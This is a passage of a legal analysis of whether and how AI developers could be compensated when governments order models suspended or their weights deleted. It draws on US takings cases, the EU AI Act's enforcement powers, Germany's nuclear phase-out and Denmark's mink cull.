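If officials had already deleted a developer's weights, Dyk's rule would leave the developer without any obvious remedy, because an injunction would come too late. Congress has since protected federal employees from most claims against them personally, such as the kind Entick brought, and it does not allow claims against the government for harm caused by officials' policy choices. The lack of an obvious remedy is a good practical reason to prefer Prost's rule, although it does not answer Dyk's argument about precedent.

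The Supreme Court did not settle the question in *Darby* because the government did not ask for review. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), published by the landlords' trade association, reports that the government twice obtained more time to ask but let the final deadline pass on November 3, 2025. The case returned to the Court of Federal Claims, and the parties began settlement talks. Fortune (2026) reported that the landlords' individual losses ranged from thousands of dollars to more than $14.5 million. The landlords filed a new complaint with 2,633 claims at the end of August 2026, according to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication. They had once asked for $26 billion, but one of their lawyers expected the government to pay about $1 billion.

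*Darby* is still a narrow victory, because the Federal Circuit held only that the landlords had stated a valid claim. Other courts have been less receptive to claims over eviction bans. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports that a federal judge in Seattle dismissed a case over state and city bans because rules about landlords and tenants are generally not physical takings. An order to switch off a model would be even harder to call a physical taking, since nobody would occupy the developer's property.

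The part of *Darby* about authority would help an AI developer more. Deciding which exports need a licence is a normal part of the Commerce Secretary's job, so Lutnick's June letter could count as authorised even if he misread the word "export". The developer's claim would be weaker if Lutnick had ignored an explicit prohibition, such as the statutory protection for informational materials.

In an export-control case, this makes it hard for the developer to win both a challenge to the order and compensation. It can usually have the order set aside only by showing that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, a test that FedEx failed. But that showing comes close to proving that the order was unauthorised under *Darby*, which would defeat a claim for compensation. A developer that loses its challenge because the agency made only an ordinary mistake has a better claim for compensation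 than one that wins. When the Administrative Procedure Act applies in full, the developer has more room to win both, since it can overturn an order for an ordinary legal error.

Congress's actions also matter. Prost distinguished *NBH Land Co. v. United States* (1978), in which the landowner could not treat a plan to expand a military base as a government taking because Congress had twice rejected it. If Congress voted against giving officials the power to shut down AI models and they used an old statute to do it anyway, the government could cite *NBH* to avoid paying.

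Prost's emphasis on good faith could let the government argue that it owes less for a flagrant abuse than for an honest mistake. In June 2021 Justice Kavanaugh warned that the CDC needed new legislation to extend its ban, but the agency issued another order in August, as the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025) recounts. An official who deliberately ignores such a warning has a weaker claim to good faith. Prost expected courts to stop an obvious abuse quickly, but they could not do so if officials had already deleted the weights.

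### Who should bear the loss

The argument for paying is based on fairness. In *Armstrong*, the case about the unfinished boats, the Supreme Court explained that the takings clause stops the government from making a few people bear costs that the whole public should share. When a shutdown protects millions of people from a cyberattack, one company's investors and employees absorb the loss. Judge David Brewer used similar reasoning in *State v. Walruff* (1886) when he held that the state could not close another Kansas brewery, built when brewing was legal, without paying. The Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Mugler* the next year.

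Having to pay owners could also make officials more careful. An agency that pays nothing for destroying a model has less reason to try sealed storage or a better filter first.

One argument against compensation is that nobody owns a right to endanger other people. *Mugler* reasoned that every owner has an implied duty not to use property in ways that injure the community. If the government had to pay for every dangerous product it shut down, taxpayers would be insuring companies against risks they had created, and developers would have less reason to find faults before release. A government short of money might also leave a dangerous model running.

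Sotomayor's concern for Baker does not apply easily to a developer, because a developer chooses to build its model and profits from it, while Baker had no part in bringing a fugitive into her house. But this argument depends on the model really being dangerous, or on the developer having been able to make it safe. It doesn't justify making a company bear the whole cost of an official's error.

### Three shutdown orders

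If attackers were using a hosted model to break into hospitals and officials ordered the developer to cut off access, the government would almost certainly owe nothing. It would be stopping a harmful use, as in *Mugler*, and the emergency would satisfy even the stricter judges. An order to delete the weights would need a separate justification, because cutting off access may already have stopped the attacks.

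The necessity defence would be stronger if intruders were inside the developer's servers and about to steal the weights, because officials could then compare deletion with destroying the terminals in Manila. But unlike the owner of a captured terminal, the developer would still have had its model if officials had done nothing, since the thief would only have copied it. The deletion would therefore not have been inevitable in Sotomayor's sense.

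If tests suggest that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but nobody has misused it, the government would probably still owe nothing for a temporary suspension, given the rulings on pandemic closures. Deletion would be a much closer case. Without an active emergency of the kind the Fifth Circuit required, the government would rely on comparisons to the infected cedars and the nuclear plant on the fault line. Both comparisons require a specific, identified danger. A general fear of more capable models would not qualify, but a reproducible test in which the model gives working instructions might, at least if no safeguard could reliably block them.

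Finally, officials might shut down a safe model because they misread a test. A harmless model is not a nuisance, but the necessity defence might still apply, depending on whether the judge asked what officials reasonably believed or what was true. *Baker* does not settle this, because both sides agreed that the police had needed to act. In the 1908 Chicago poultry case, the inspectors would have had to prove afterwards that the food was bad, which suggests that it should matter whether the danger was real.

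Even so, the developer would probably get nothing for a mistaken suspension of a few weeks, because its loss would be too small to count as a taking. If officials had deleted the weights, the developer would have a much stronger claim than in either of the other cases. The government could not show that it had prevented any harm, and under *Darby* it could not avoid paying just because the official had also misread the law.

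## Where to claim compensation and how much would be owed

A developer that overcomes those defences has to sue in a court that can award money but usually cannot lift the order. The developer would recover roughly what a buyer would have paid for the model, which may be far less than the profits it expected. Its customers, suppliers and investors would usually recover nothing.

### Suing the federal government

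The Tucker Act lets owners sue the United States for compensation. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, as Marzulla's *Federal Takings FAQs* explains. A judge decides the case without a jury.

An owner may lose this route if Congress has provided another one. The Federal Circuit rejected a raisin company's takings claim over storage bins because a farm statute had its own procedure for such complaints. In June 2026 the court ruled against a computer scientist because a separate statute covers copyright claims against the government, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit* (2026). A developer would therefore do better to base its claim on trade secrets than on copyright in the weights.

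Title 28 of the U.S. Code gives an owner six years to sue. After a deletion, the six years would normally start on the day the developer destroyed the weights. The court must enforce this limit even if the government does not raise it. For example, the federal eviction ban began in September 2020, and Poist told landlords that they could join the *Darby* case only through August 2026.

The hardest rule to work around is 28 U.S.C. § 1500, which bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim if the same plaintiff already has a suit pending in another court, over the same claim, against the United States or its officials. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court held that two suits involve the same claim if they rest on substantially the same facts, even if they seek different remedies. A developer that has asked a district court to lift a shutdown order may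 therefore have to finish that case before it can seek compensation.

Suing in district court first can defeat a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims. Ministerio Roca Solida, a Nevada landowner, complained that a federal water project had diverted a stream away from its property. It sued in district court and filed its takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims two days later, which dismissed the claim because of the earlier suit, according to Midpage's *Ministerio Roca Solida v. United States*.

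A developer can try suing for compensation first and asking a district judge for an injunction afterwards, because § 1500 depends on what was pending on the day the developer filed its compensation claim. A 1965 decision, *Tecon Engineers v. United States*, allows this, although the Supreme Court criticised that decision in *Tohono*. The developer could also argue that its two suits concern different facts. In *Bailey v. United States*, a Court of Federal Claims judge thought that a shared permit refusal or agency order was not enough to trigger § 1500. Filing the compensation claim first is safer than relying on this argument. A customer's lawsuit would not block the developer's claim, because § 1500 covers only suits by the same plaintiff or someone who has taken over its claim.

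Rose Acre Farms, an egg producer, brought its cases one after the other. In 1990 the Agriculture Department restricted egg sales from three of its farms after salmonella outbreaks made more than 400 people ill. The company challenged the restrictions and lost, then sued for compensation in October 1992, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Uneasy over eggs*. It won $5.4 million, but the Federal Circuit reversed that award in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009), more than 16 years after the company had filed. A developer that waits like this also risks missing the six-year deadline. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Tohono*, argued that the Court of Federal Claims should be able to pause the second case instead of dismissing it, as Courthouse News reported.

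Interest makes up for some of the delay. In *Pete v. United States*, the government had banned commerce in a wilderness area on the Canadian border, which left the owners of three large houseboats with no use for them. The Court of Claims awarded $153,000 plus 6% annual interest from January 1966. By the time the court set that amount in 1976, the interest exceeded $90,000.

The owners also recovered $31,293.79 in legal costs. Government lawyers argued that only landowners could claim these costs, but the court found no such limit in the statute. A developer that wins compensation for deleted weights should therefore also be able to recover reasonable fees for its lawyers and appraisers. The Treasury's Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, normally pays these awards, so the agency that gave the order may have little financial reason to be careful.

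### Suing a state or a city

An owner can sue a local government in federal court as soon as it takes property without paying. Until 2019, the owner had to seek compensation under state law first, and losing in state court usually ended the case. The Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Knick v. Township of Scott*, in which a landowner challenged a Pennsylvania township's rule that she open part of her land to visitors because it might contain an old graveyard. An AI developer shut down by a city could ask one federal judge both to lift the order and to award compensation.

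*Knick* is less useful against a state, because states are immune from most claims for money in federal court and most appeals courts have applied that immunity to takings claims. If a Florida state agency ordered OpenAI to delete a model, OpenAI would normally have to seek compensation in Florida's courts. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), the Supreme Court left landowners to pursue a claim under state law after a highway barrier flooded their property. Time limits can also be much shorter. A federal civil-rights suit against a California city must begin within two years.

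### Suing for negligence

Suppose officials order a deletion because a technician carelessly misread a test. The Tucker Act does not cover negligence, so the developer would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many suits over federal employees' negligence. But Congress excluded claims based on a "discretionary function". Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), this exception applies if officials had a choice about what to do and that kind of choice involves public policy. Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to keep fits that description well. The exception applies even if the officials abused their discretion.

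Officials have no such protection when they ignore a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz*, a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family claimed the government had licensed it without receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials had no discretion to skip that step. A developer could make the same argument if officials ordered a deletion without first repeating a test that a regulation required.

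The developer could also reasonably argue that misreading a test involves no policy judgment, but the government would reply that the decision to delete caused the loss, not the technician's mistake. The Act's other exclusions include one for interference with contract rights, which would make it difficult to recover for lost customers.

### What a buyer would have paid

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller when the government took the property. The Supreme Court explained in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that this covers only value that can pass from one owner to another, so an owner gets nothing extra for a personal attachment or an unusual need. Compensation also does not depend on what the government gained, so a developer could not claim a share of the billions that deleting its model might have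 saved, and officials could not pay less because they had gained nothing they could use.

Market value is the default, but courts sometimes use another measure. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), a Michigan county sold a family's home at auction for $76,008 over a tax debt of about $2,200, although it had assessed the home at $194,400. The Supreme Court held that the auction price was the right starting point for compensation if the sale was fair. It relied on the long history of tax sales and on owners' chance to avoid them by borrowing or selling first. A developer facing an immediate deletion order has no similar chance to avoid the loss.

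Courts usually refuse to add lost profits to the compensation. A buyer already pays more for property that earns more, so adding the expected profits to the price would count them twice. Courts also treat damage to the owner's business as a side effect of the taking. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Army took land from a Maryland family that grew and canned a special kind of corn. The family received the value of the land but nothing for the business, which it could not re-establish elsewhere.

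*Kimball* made an exception for a temporary taking. In November 1942 the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, and washed soldiers' clothes there until March 1946. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and about $46,000 for damage to the plant. The company had stopped serving its own customers and said it had lost all their business by the time it got the plant back.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could also claim for the temporary loss of those customer relationships, part of what it called "going-concern value". An owner that loses its premises for good can usually move the business, but Kimball could not sensibly buy a second laundry because the Army might return the first at the end of any year. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the company's customers.

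A developer with only one model might be in a similar position while it waited for officials to lift a suspension. One with other models to sell could keep many of its customers, so its claim would be weaker. Either would still have to explain why *Kimball* applies when the government has not taken over its business.

### Pricing a deleted model

In a hypothetical case, officials order a developer to delete a model because it can give users instructions for making a pathogen. The model had one year of commercial life left and, after running costs, would have earned $250 million, $200 million, $100 million and $50 million in the next four quarters. The developer still has its data and code, and could train a close substitute in three months for $200 million.

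The loss is $200 million if measured by replacement cost, but that excludes sales lost during the three months without a model. The Agriculture Department faced the same problem when it destroyed hens to stop avian influenza in the 1980s. According to GAO, the congressional auditor, the department based payments on 26 weeks of expected net revenue, because a new flock needed at least that long to reach full production.

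Discounted future income puts a value on what the model would have earned. A buyer pays less today for money that will arrive later and might not arrive at all. If buyers expect a return of 5% a quarter, and each quarter's income arrives at its end, the calculation in millions of dollars is:

250/1.05 + 200/1.05² + 100/1.05³ + 50/1.05⁴ = 547

Replacing the weights would cost $438 million: $200 million for retraining and $238 million, in today's value, for the first quarter's income lost in the meantime. A buyer with the same data and code would not pay more than that for the old weights. Retraining might also be cheaper than the developer admits. Musser notes that distillation can recreate a model's behaviour for far less money, and the developer may have saved many of the old model's answers to use for this. But replacement cost is little use if officials also forbid the developer to train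 the same kind of model again.

Both calculations leave out the fault, which an informed buyer would know about. Suppose a repair costs $40 million, takes the first quarter and has a 60% chance of producing a model that officials will allow. The income from the remaining three quarters is worth $309 million today. Sixty per cent of that is $185 million, and subtracting the cost of the repair leaves $145 million.

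| Method | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Retraining cost alone | $200 million |
| Retraining cost and income lost meanwhile | $438 million |
| Discounted income, ignoring the fault | $547 million |
| Discounted income, with the fault known | $145 million |

A court would probably aim for $145 million, because fair market value is based on what an informed buyer would pay. It would use replacement cost mainly as a check. In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), a Lutheran organisation wanted about $5.8 million to build substitutes for three summer camps that the government valued at $485,400. The Supreme Court held that the organisation was entitled only to the camps' market value.

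The hypothetical buyer used to value the system should know about the fault but not about the coming deletion, because courts generally disregard price changes caused by the government's project. Otherwise officials could reduce the compensation owed by announcing the deletion a month early. If the test that found the fault turned out to be wrong, the developer would argue that the court should ignore the fault as well, since the government had created the scare.

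Proving any of these numbers would be difficult. Developers rarely sell a leading model's weights separately. The price of an AI company also covers its staff and data, and a licence fee doesn't buy ownership of the model. When property seldom changes hands, *Kimball* lets courts consider other evidence, including its value to the owner as a clue to what others would pay. But it requires "solid evidence" that an intangible asset had a market value. Unlike a landowner, who can expect some compensation, a developer that fails to prove a market for its weights could get nothing.

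Deletion makes this worse because no expert can run the model afterwards. The developer would have to rely on saved test results, sales records and forecasts that it made before the dispute. Small disagreements could then change the award substantially. If the repair had a 30% chance of success instead of 60%, the model in the example would be worth only $53 million.

### Pricing a short suspension

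If officials suspended the same model for the first 19 days of the year, a court would almost certainly find no taking. If it did find one, it would normally award rental value, meaning what someone would have paid to use the model for those days.

Kimball had asked instead for the fall in its property's value while the Army held it. The Supreme Court refused, partly because an owner whose property lost no value in that time would get nothing. An AI developer might prefer Kimball's method, since models lose value quickly, but may not need it, because the laundry's rent included normal depreciation as well as a return on the value of its property.

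The same approach works for the invented model if nobody knows of a fault. Its value would fall by $223 million over the first quarter, from $547 million to $324 million. A 5% return on the starting value adds $27 million, so the rent for the quarter would be $250 million, the same as the quarter's income. The rent for 19 of the quarter's 91 days would be about $52 million. A real renter would offer less in order to make a profit.

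The rent for a model with a known fault could be close to zero, because anyone who rented it would spend those 19 days repairing it. The value of the claim therefore depends heavily on whether the danger was real.

If one in ten customers never came back, the developer would lose roughly another $55 million in income over the rest of the year. *Kimball* probably does not cover that loss, because it limited payment to the value of the customer relationships during the Army's occupation.

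Courts have applied the same limits to gold miners. The government barred the Yuba companies from mining for almost six years before it withdrew the ban (Claims Court, now the Court of Federal Claims, 1986). The Federal Circuit later upheld compensation based on rental value and rejected the companies' claim for lost profits.

### Customers, cloud hosts and investors

People who never owned the model also lose money in a shutdown. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the case about the requisitioned steel, the buyer claimed a loss of $990,000 but recovered nothing, because the government had ended its contract without taking it over. Justice George Sutherland wrote, "Frustration and appropriation are essentially different things." He worried that the government would otherwise have to pay for an "appalling number" of contracts disrupted by the war.

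This reasoning would defeat most customers' claims, as well as a claim by a cloud company whose chips stood idle because the developer could no longer use them. Investors have a different problem, which is that the claim belongs to the developer because it owns the weights. Shareholders benefit only if the developer recovers something.

A customer would have a better case if the government took over its contract. The Supreme Court ordered payment in *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), where the government had taken over an unfinished ship and kept the benefit of the buyer's payments and plans. To be comparable, an AI order would have to give the government the computing capacity that a customer had reserved and paid for. Foreign customers can sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their own country lets Americans sue its government.

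Legion LegalTech sued the US government but not the developer, Anthropic, as Thubron noted in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off*. A claim against Anthropic for breach of contract would probably have failed, because American contract law usually excuses a company that cannot perform without disobeying a government order. *Omnia* cites a British case from the First World War in which wheat sellers owed their buyer nothing after the government requisitioned the wheat.

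A contract can divide the loss differently. A customer could negotiate a refund, the right to leave early or access to an older model. A cloud host could require the developer to pay for reserved chips even if it doesn't use them. But a contract can also remove what little protection a customer has. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court held that a tenant whose lease ended automatically when the government took the building had no right to share in the compensation. Terms that end a customer's access whenever an official orders it could likewise leave the customer with no right to compensation.

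Ordinary insurance is unlikely to cover losses from a shutdown order. Business-interruption policies usually require physical loss or damage, which is why most American courts rejected claims from restaurants and shops closed during the pandemic. Many policies also exclude losses from government seizure or destruction. A customer would need a policy that expressly covered a supplier's shutdown by government order. Political-risk insurance covers expropriation, but insurers sell it mainly to companies investing abroad.

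## Property claims in Europe and under investment treaties

American courts first decide whether an order is a taking, and only then consider compensation. European courts usually treat compensation as one factor in whether a restriction is lawful. A developer can therefore win a European property case while still owning its model, or lose the model permanently and receive no compensation.

### Taking property away and controlling its use

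The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including every member of the European Union (EU). Article 1 of its first protocol, an addition to the original treaty, protects the possessions of companies as well as people. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving an owner of property and controlling its use. Other interference falls under a general right to enjoy one's possessions in peace.

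The distinction affects how much the state must pay. In *James v. United Kingdom* (1986), the Duke of Westminster's trustees challenged a law that let long-term tenants buy their houses cheaply. The Court upheld the law, but said that depriving an owner of property without paying an amount reasonably related to its value would normally be disproportionate. No similar presumption applies when a state only controls use.

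In both situations the Court asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. Relevant factors include compensation, how long the restriction lasts and how much warning the owner had. IHRDA, a human-rights law institute, notes that this test is less strict than the one for restrictions on speech, but that a state can fail it by giving the owner few ways to challenge the measure.

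In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), Stockholm held permits to expropriate two properties, one for 23 years and the other for 8. It never took either property, but the owners could not build on them in the meantime. The Court held by ten votes to nine that this failed the fair-balance test, because the owners could neither get the period shortened nor claim compensation. An open-ended suspension of an AI model would raise the same objection much sooner, because models become outdated quickly.

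A short suspension would probably count as control of use, and the developer would probably lose. In *Pinnacle Meat Processors v. United Kingdom* (1998), companies that removed meat from cattle skulls lost their whole business when Britain banned the practice during the "mad cow disease" crisis. The human rights commission that screened cases for the Court at the time rejected their claim, although they had received no compensation.

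The European Court of Human Rights may treat an order to delete an AI model as a control on the use of property rather than a deprivation of it. Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for teenagers with a chapter on sex. British police seized his stock, and magistrates ordered its destruction as obscene. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the Court agreed that this had permanently deprived him of property, but it applied the more lenient rule on control of use because states may destroy things that have been lawfully judged illicit and dangerous. Officials could cite *Handyside* after a court had found a model illegal, but the case would help them much less if they had ordered a developer to delete a lawful model.

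Whichever rule applies, the state needs a legal basis for its actions. In *Iatridis v. Greece* (1999), the authorities kept a man out of his open-air cinema after a Greek court had cancelled his eviction. The Strasbourg Court found a violation without weighing the public interest. The lack of legal authority for an order therefore strengthens a property claim in Strasbourg, though it can defeat one in the United States.

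### The EU's own charter

The EU has not joined the Convention, so a developer challenging an EU order would rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 17 allows deprivation of property only with "fair compensation being paid in good time" and says that intellectual property shall be protected. Schabas (2015) writes in *Article 1. Protection of property* that the drafters meant Article 17 to have the same scope as the Convention's article on property.

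Other articles of the Charter cover procedure. An EU body that plans a measure against a particular company must first hear the company and let it see its file, and must give reasons for the measure. Anyone whose EU rights have been violated has the right to an effective remedy in court.

The promise of fair compensation does not always apply when officials destroy something dangerous. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), two Scottish fish farms had to destroy stock because of contagious diseases, and Britain refused to compensate them. The EU's Court of Justice held that the right to property did not require compensation. The measures were urgent, and they allowed the farms to restock and continue operating. A developer could distinguish its case if officials also forbade it to train a replacement.

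### What the AI Act lets officials order

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for supervising general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission does this through its AI Office. Its main power, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, is to request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

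The AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to Sorainen's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 93 does not mention stopping training or deleting weights. The Commission could try to call either one a "mitigation measure", which it may request after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It would then have to explain why keeping the model off the European market was not enough.

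The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Article 93 unchanged. It also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems (the products built on a model) whose provider, or another company in the same group, makes the model. ChatGPT would normally qualify.

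For these systems the AI Office now has the powers of a product-safety authority. The measures listed in the product-safety regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) include "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable", which is the closest EU law comes to an express power to order deletion. But the regulation requires corrective action to be proportionate, and a company in California can make its chatbot inoperable in Europe by blocking European users. The weights are also part of the model, which has its own rules in Article 93. An order to erase them everywhere would be very hard to defend under the product-safety regulation.

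### The hearing a developer would get in Brussels

Developers have more definite hearing rights under the AI Act than under the US Constitution. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision that gives model providers the procedural rights in the product-safety regulation. The 2026 amendments extend those rights to providers of the systems that the AI Office supervises. An order must state its exact grounds and tell the company how to challenge it. The company must have at least 10 working days to respond before the order is made. If the matter is too urgent for that, officials must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order. An order with as little explanation as Commerce's June letter would have trouble meeting the requirement to state exact grounds.

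According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), more detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed, and a small number of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the unredacted file. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents.

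The same regulation lets the Commission act much faster. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, it may order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. Under this regulation, the provider has no right to see the file until the preliminary findings, so the provider could lose its European customers before it saw the evidence.

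A developer could argue that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power. It adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act, one on evaluating models and one on procedures for fines. Neither mentions taking a model off the market in an emergency. The EU's law on online platforms, by contrast, expressly allows interim measures. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. No court has ruled on this, but the objection seems serious.

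### Review and damages in the EU courts

A developer has two months and ten days to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission order. The Commission might object that an Article 93 "request" is not a binding decision, but the request should be reviewable because the developer can be fined for ignoring it.

A shutdown order stays in force during a court challenge unless a judge suspends it, and suspension is hard to get. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, because it might make human infections harder to treat. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban, and in September 2002 the court upheld it in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*, holding that officials may act on incomplete scientific evidence but not on a purely hypothetical risk. That standard would probably allow an order based on a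 reproducible test of a model, but not one based only on speculation about future models.

A company that wants damages must prove that the EU seriously breached a rule meant to protect it and that the breach directly caused its loss. The leading case is *Bergaderm v. Commission* (2000). Bergaderm made a sun oil containing substances that the Commission suspected of causing cancer. The Commission restricted the substances, and the company went into liquidation. It recovered nothing because it could not show that the Commission had manifestly and gravely exceeded its discretion.

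A company that proves a violation may still recover very little. In 2001 the European Commission blocked the French company Schneider Electric's takeover of a rival, Legrand. A court annulled the decision because the Commission had not given Schneider a proper chance to answer one of the Commission's objections. Schneider, which had sold Legrand in the meantime, claimed about €1.7 billion. In 2009 the Court of Justice awarded it only the cost of taking part in the reopened merger review. The court reasoned that a proper hearing would not necessarily have led to approval, and that Schneider had chosen to sell when it did. A developer that sold its European business during a suspension could be denied compensation for its losses on the sale for the same reasons.

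The EU generally owes nothing for losses caused by lawful legislation. In *FIAMM v. Council* (2008), the Court of Justice allowed for a claim when a law damages the very substance of someone's property rights and provides no compensation. But such a law would be unlawful, so an AI developer would still have to prove illegality.

### Germany's nuclear power stations

Germany decided to give up nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima accident. A 2002 law gave each power station a fixed allowance of electricity to produce before it had to close. Operators could transfer allowances between stations, and the law set no final closing date. In December 2010, under a new government, parliament granted extra allowances, enough to run each station for an average of 12 more years.

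Within days of the start of the Fukushima accident on March 11, 2011, Germany's federal government announced a three-month halt for the country's oldest reactors, and state officials ordered the operators to shut them down. The energy company RWE received its order for two reactors at Biblis, in Hesse, on March 18 and sued in April.

A Hesse court ruled in 2013 that the Biblis order was unlawful because, according to Power Magazine, officials had not properly heard RWE and the state ministry had exceeded its discretion. Germany's top administrative court rejected the state's appeal. The ruling could not restart the reactors, because a law passed in the summer of 2011 had already closed them permanently.

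Another company, EnBW, obeyed the order. According to Energy Transition's *EnBW* (2016), it sought €261 million in damages for two reactors but had never challenged the order. A Bonn court dismissed the claim in April 2016 because, as DW reports, EnBW should have sued straight away. E.ON lost a similar case. German law generally denies damages to people who could have prevented their loss by going to court. A developer that negotiated over a shutdown in Germany, as Anthropic did in the United States, would be wise to file a challenge as well.

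The law that took effect in August 2011 cancelled the extra allowances and set a closing date for every reactor. The operators challenged it, and in December 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2016) upheld most of the law in *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*. It held that the state had not expropriated anything, because expropriation under the German constitution requires the state or someone else to acquire the property. On that reasoning, an order to delete a model's weights would not be an expropriation either.

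The operators still won part of their case. A law that restricts property without acquiring it must be proportionate, and sometimes it is proportionate only if the state pays or softens the blow in another way. The court went through the losses separately:

| What the operators lost | Did the state owe them something? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances from 2002 that two companies could no longer use up | Yes: payment, longer running times or another settlement | The allowances were part of the bargain for the first phase-out |
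| Extra allowances from December 2010 | No | They were a political gift that the operators had not earned and had held for only months |
| Investments made between December 8, 2010 and March 16, 2011 because of the extra allowances | Yes: some form of settlement | Parliament itself had encouraged the spending |

The judges also accepted that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident revealed no new danger in German reactors. They thought parliament could take into account a change in public awareness of the risk when regulating a high-risk technology. A European legislature could use this reasoning to restrict AI models after an accident involving someone else's model. But the ruling concerned an act of parliament and an industry that had been heavily regulated for decades.

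The court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament passed a compensation scheme that year, but the scheme depended on a binding answer from the European Commission, which never came. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the court ruled that the scheme had never taken effect. It would have been inadequate anyway, because companies had to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors without knowing what terms they would have to accept. If they refused terms that later turned out to be adequate, they risked getting no compensation.

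Vattenfall, a company owned by the Swedish state, also brought an arbitration claim in May 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* (2021) puts the claim at €4.7 billion. Vattenfall alleged expropriation and unfair treatment, among other things. The ICSID tribunal's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) described the dispute as about whether owners should be paid for closing plants early, not whether Germany should have nuclear power. The case was discontinued without a decision on whether Germany was liable.

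The parties settled in March 2021. The companies dropped every case in return for about €2.428 billion, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON's nuclear subsidiary. Most of the money was for electricity the companies could no longer produce. Greentech Media's *Germany settles nuclear phase out legal disputes* attributes the two smaller payments to wasted investments.

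Germany handled its exit from coal differently. In 2020 it set closing dates by law and agreed in advance to pay the main lignite companies €4.35 billion, in a contract that restricted their right to sue. It held auctions in which owners of hard-coal plants bid for payments to close. The government probably paid more readily than a court would have required, but it avoided another ten years of litigation.

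### Denmark's mink

On November 4, 2020, Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers would have to kill every mink in the country, roughly 15 million animals. The coronavirus was spreading on mink farms, and health officials feared that a mutated strain, Cluster 5, would make future vaccines less effective.

The government had legal power to kill infected herds and those nearby, but not healthy mink elsewhere, and it admitted this within days. It then tried to rush a law through parliament, but the opposition refused the votes needed for an emergency procedure. Officials told farmers outside the infected areas that the order was really a recommendation. By then the cull was well under way, and it continued. On November 19 the health ministry announced that Cluster 5 had probably died out.

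On December 21, when hardly any mink were left, Parliament passed a law that authorised the cull and banned mink farming until the end of 2021. In January 2021 the government and several parties agreed on compensation of up to 18.8 billion kroner, about €2.5 billion. The Danish constitution requires full compensation when the state makes someone give up property. The package covered the farmers' future income, buildings and equipment, and it also compensated some businesses that depended on the farmers, such as feed producers. Under American takings law, those businesses would have received nothing, and the farmers probably much less.

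In June 2022, an official commission of inquiry found that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, but that she had not known the order lacked a legal basis. It criticised several senior officials more severely, including the head of her department. Parliament reprimanded Frederiksen but did not pursue impeachment. One of the parties that kept her in power then demanded an early election, which she won.

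The Danish government had ordered the cull without legal authority, but it obtained a law to extend the ban on mink farming for another year before the first ban ran out. Farmers could start again in 2023, but only a handful did. The case is the nearest European equivalent to deleting a model's weights without authority, because a later statute could legalize the cull and compensate farmers but could not restore the breeding stock they had developed over generations.

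### When a foreign investor can bring a claim

Investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration and claim money. Most forbid expropriation without payment, including *indirect* expropriation, in which the investor keeps legal title but a government measure has much the same effect as a seizure. Under recent U.S. treaties, tribunals identify indirect expropriation using factors that closely follow the *Penn Central* test.

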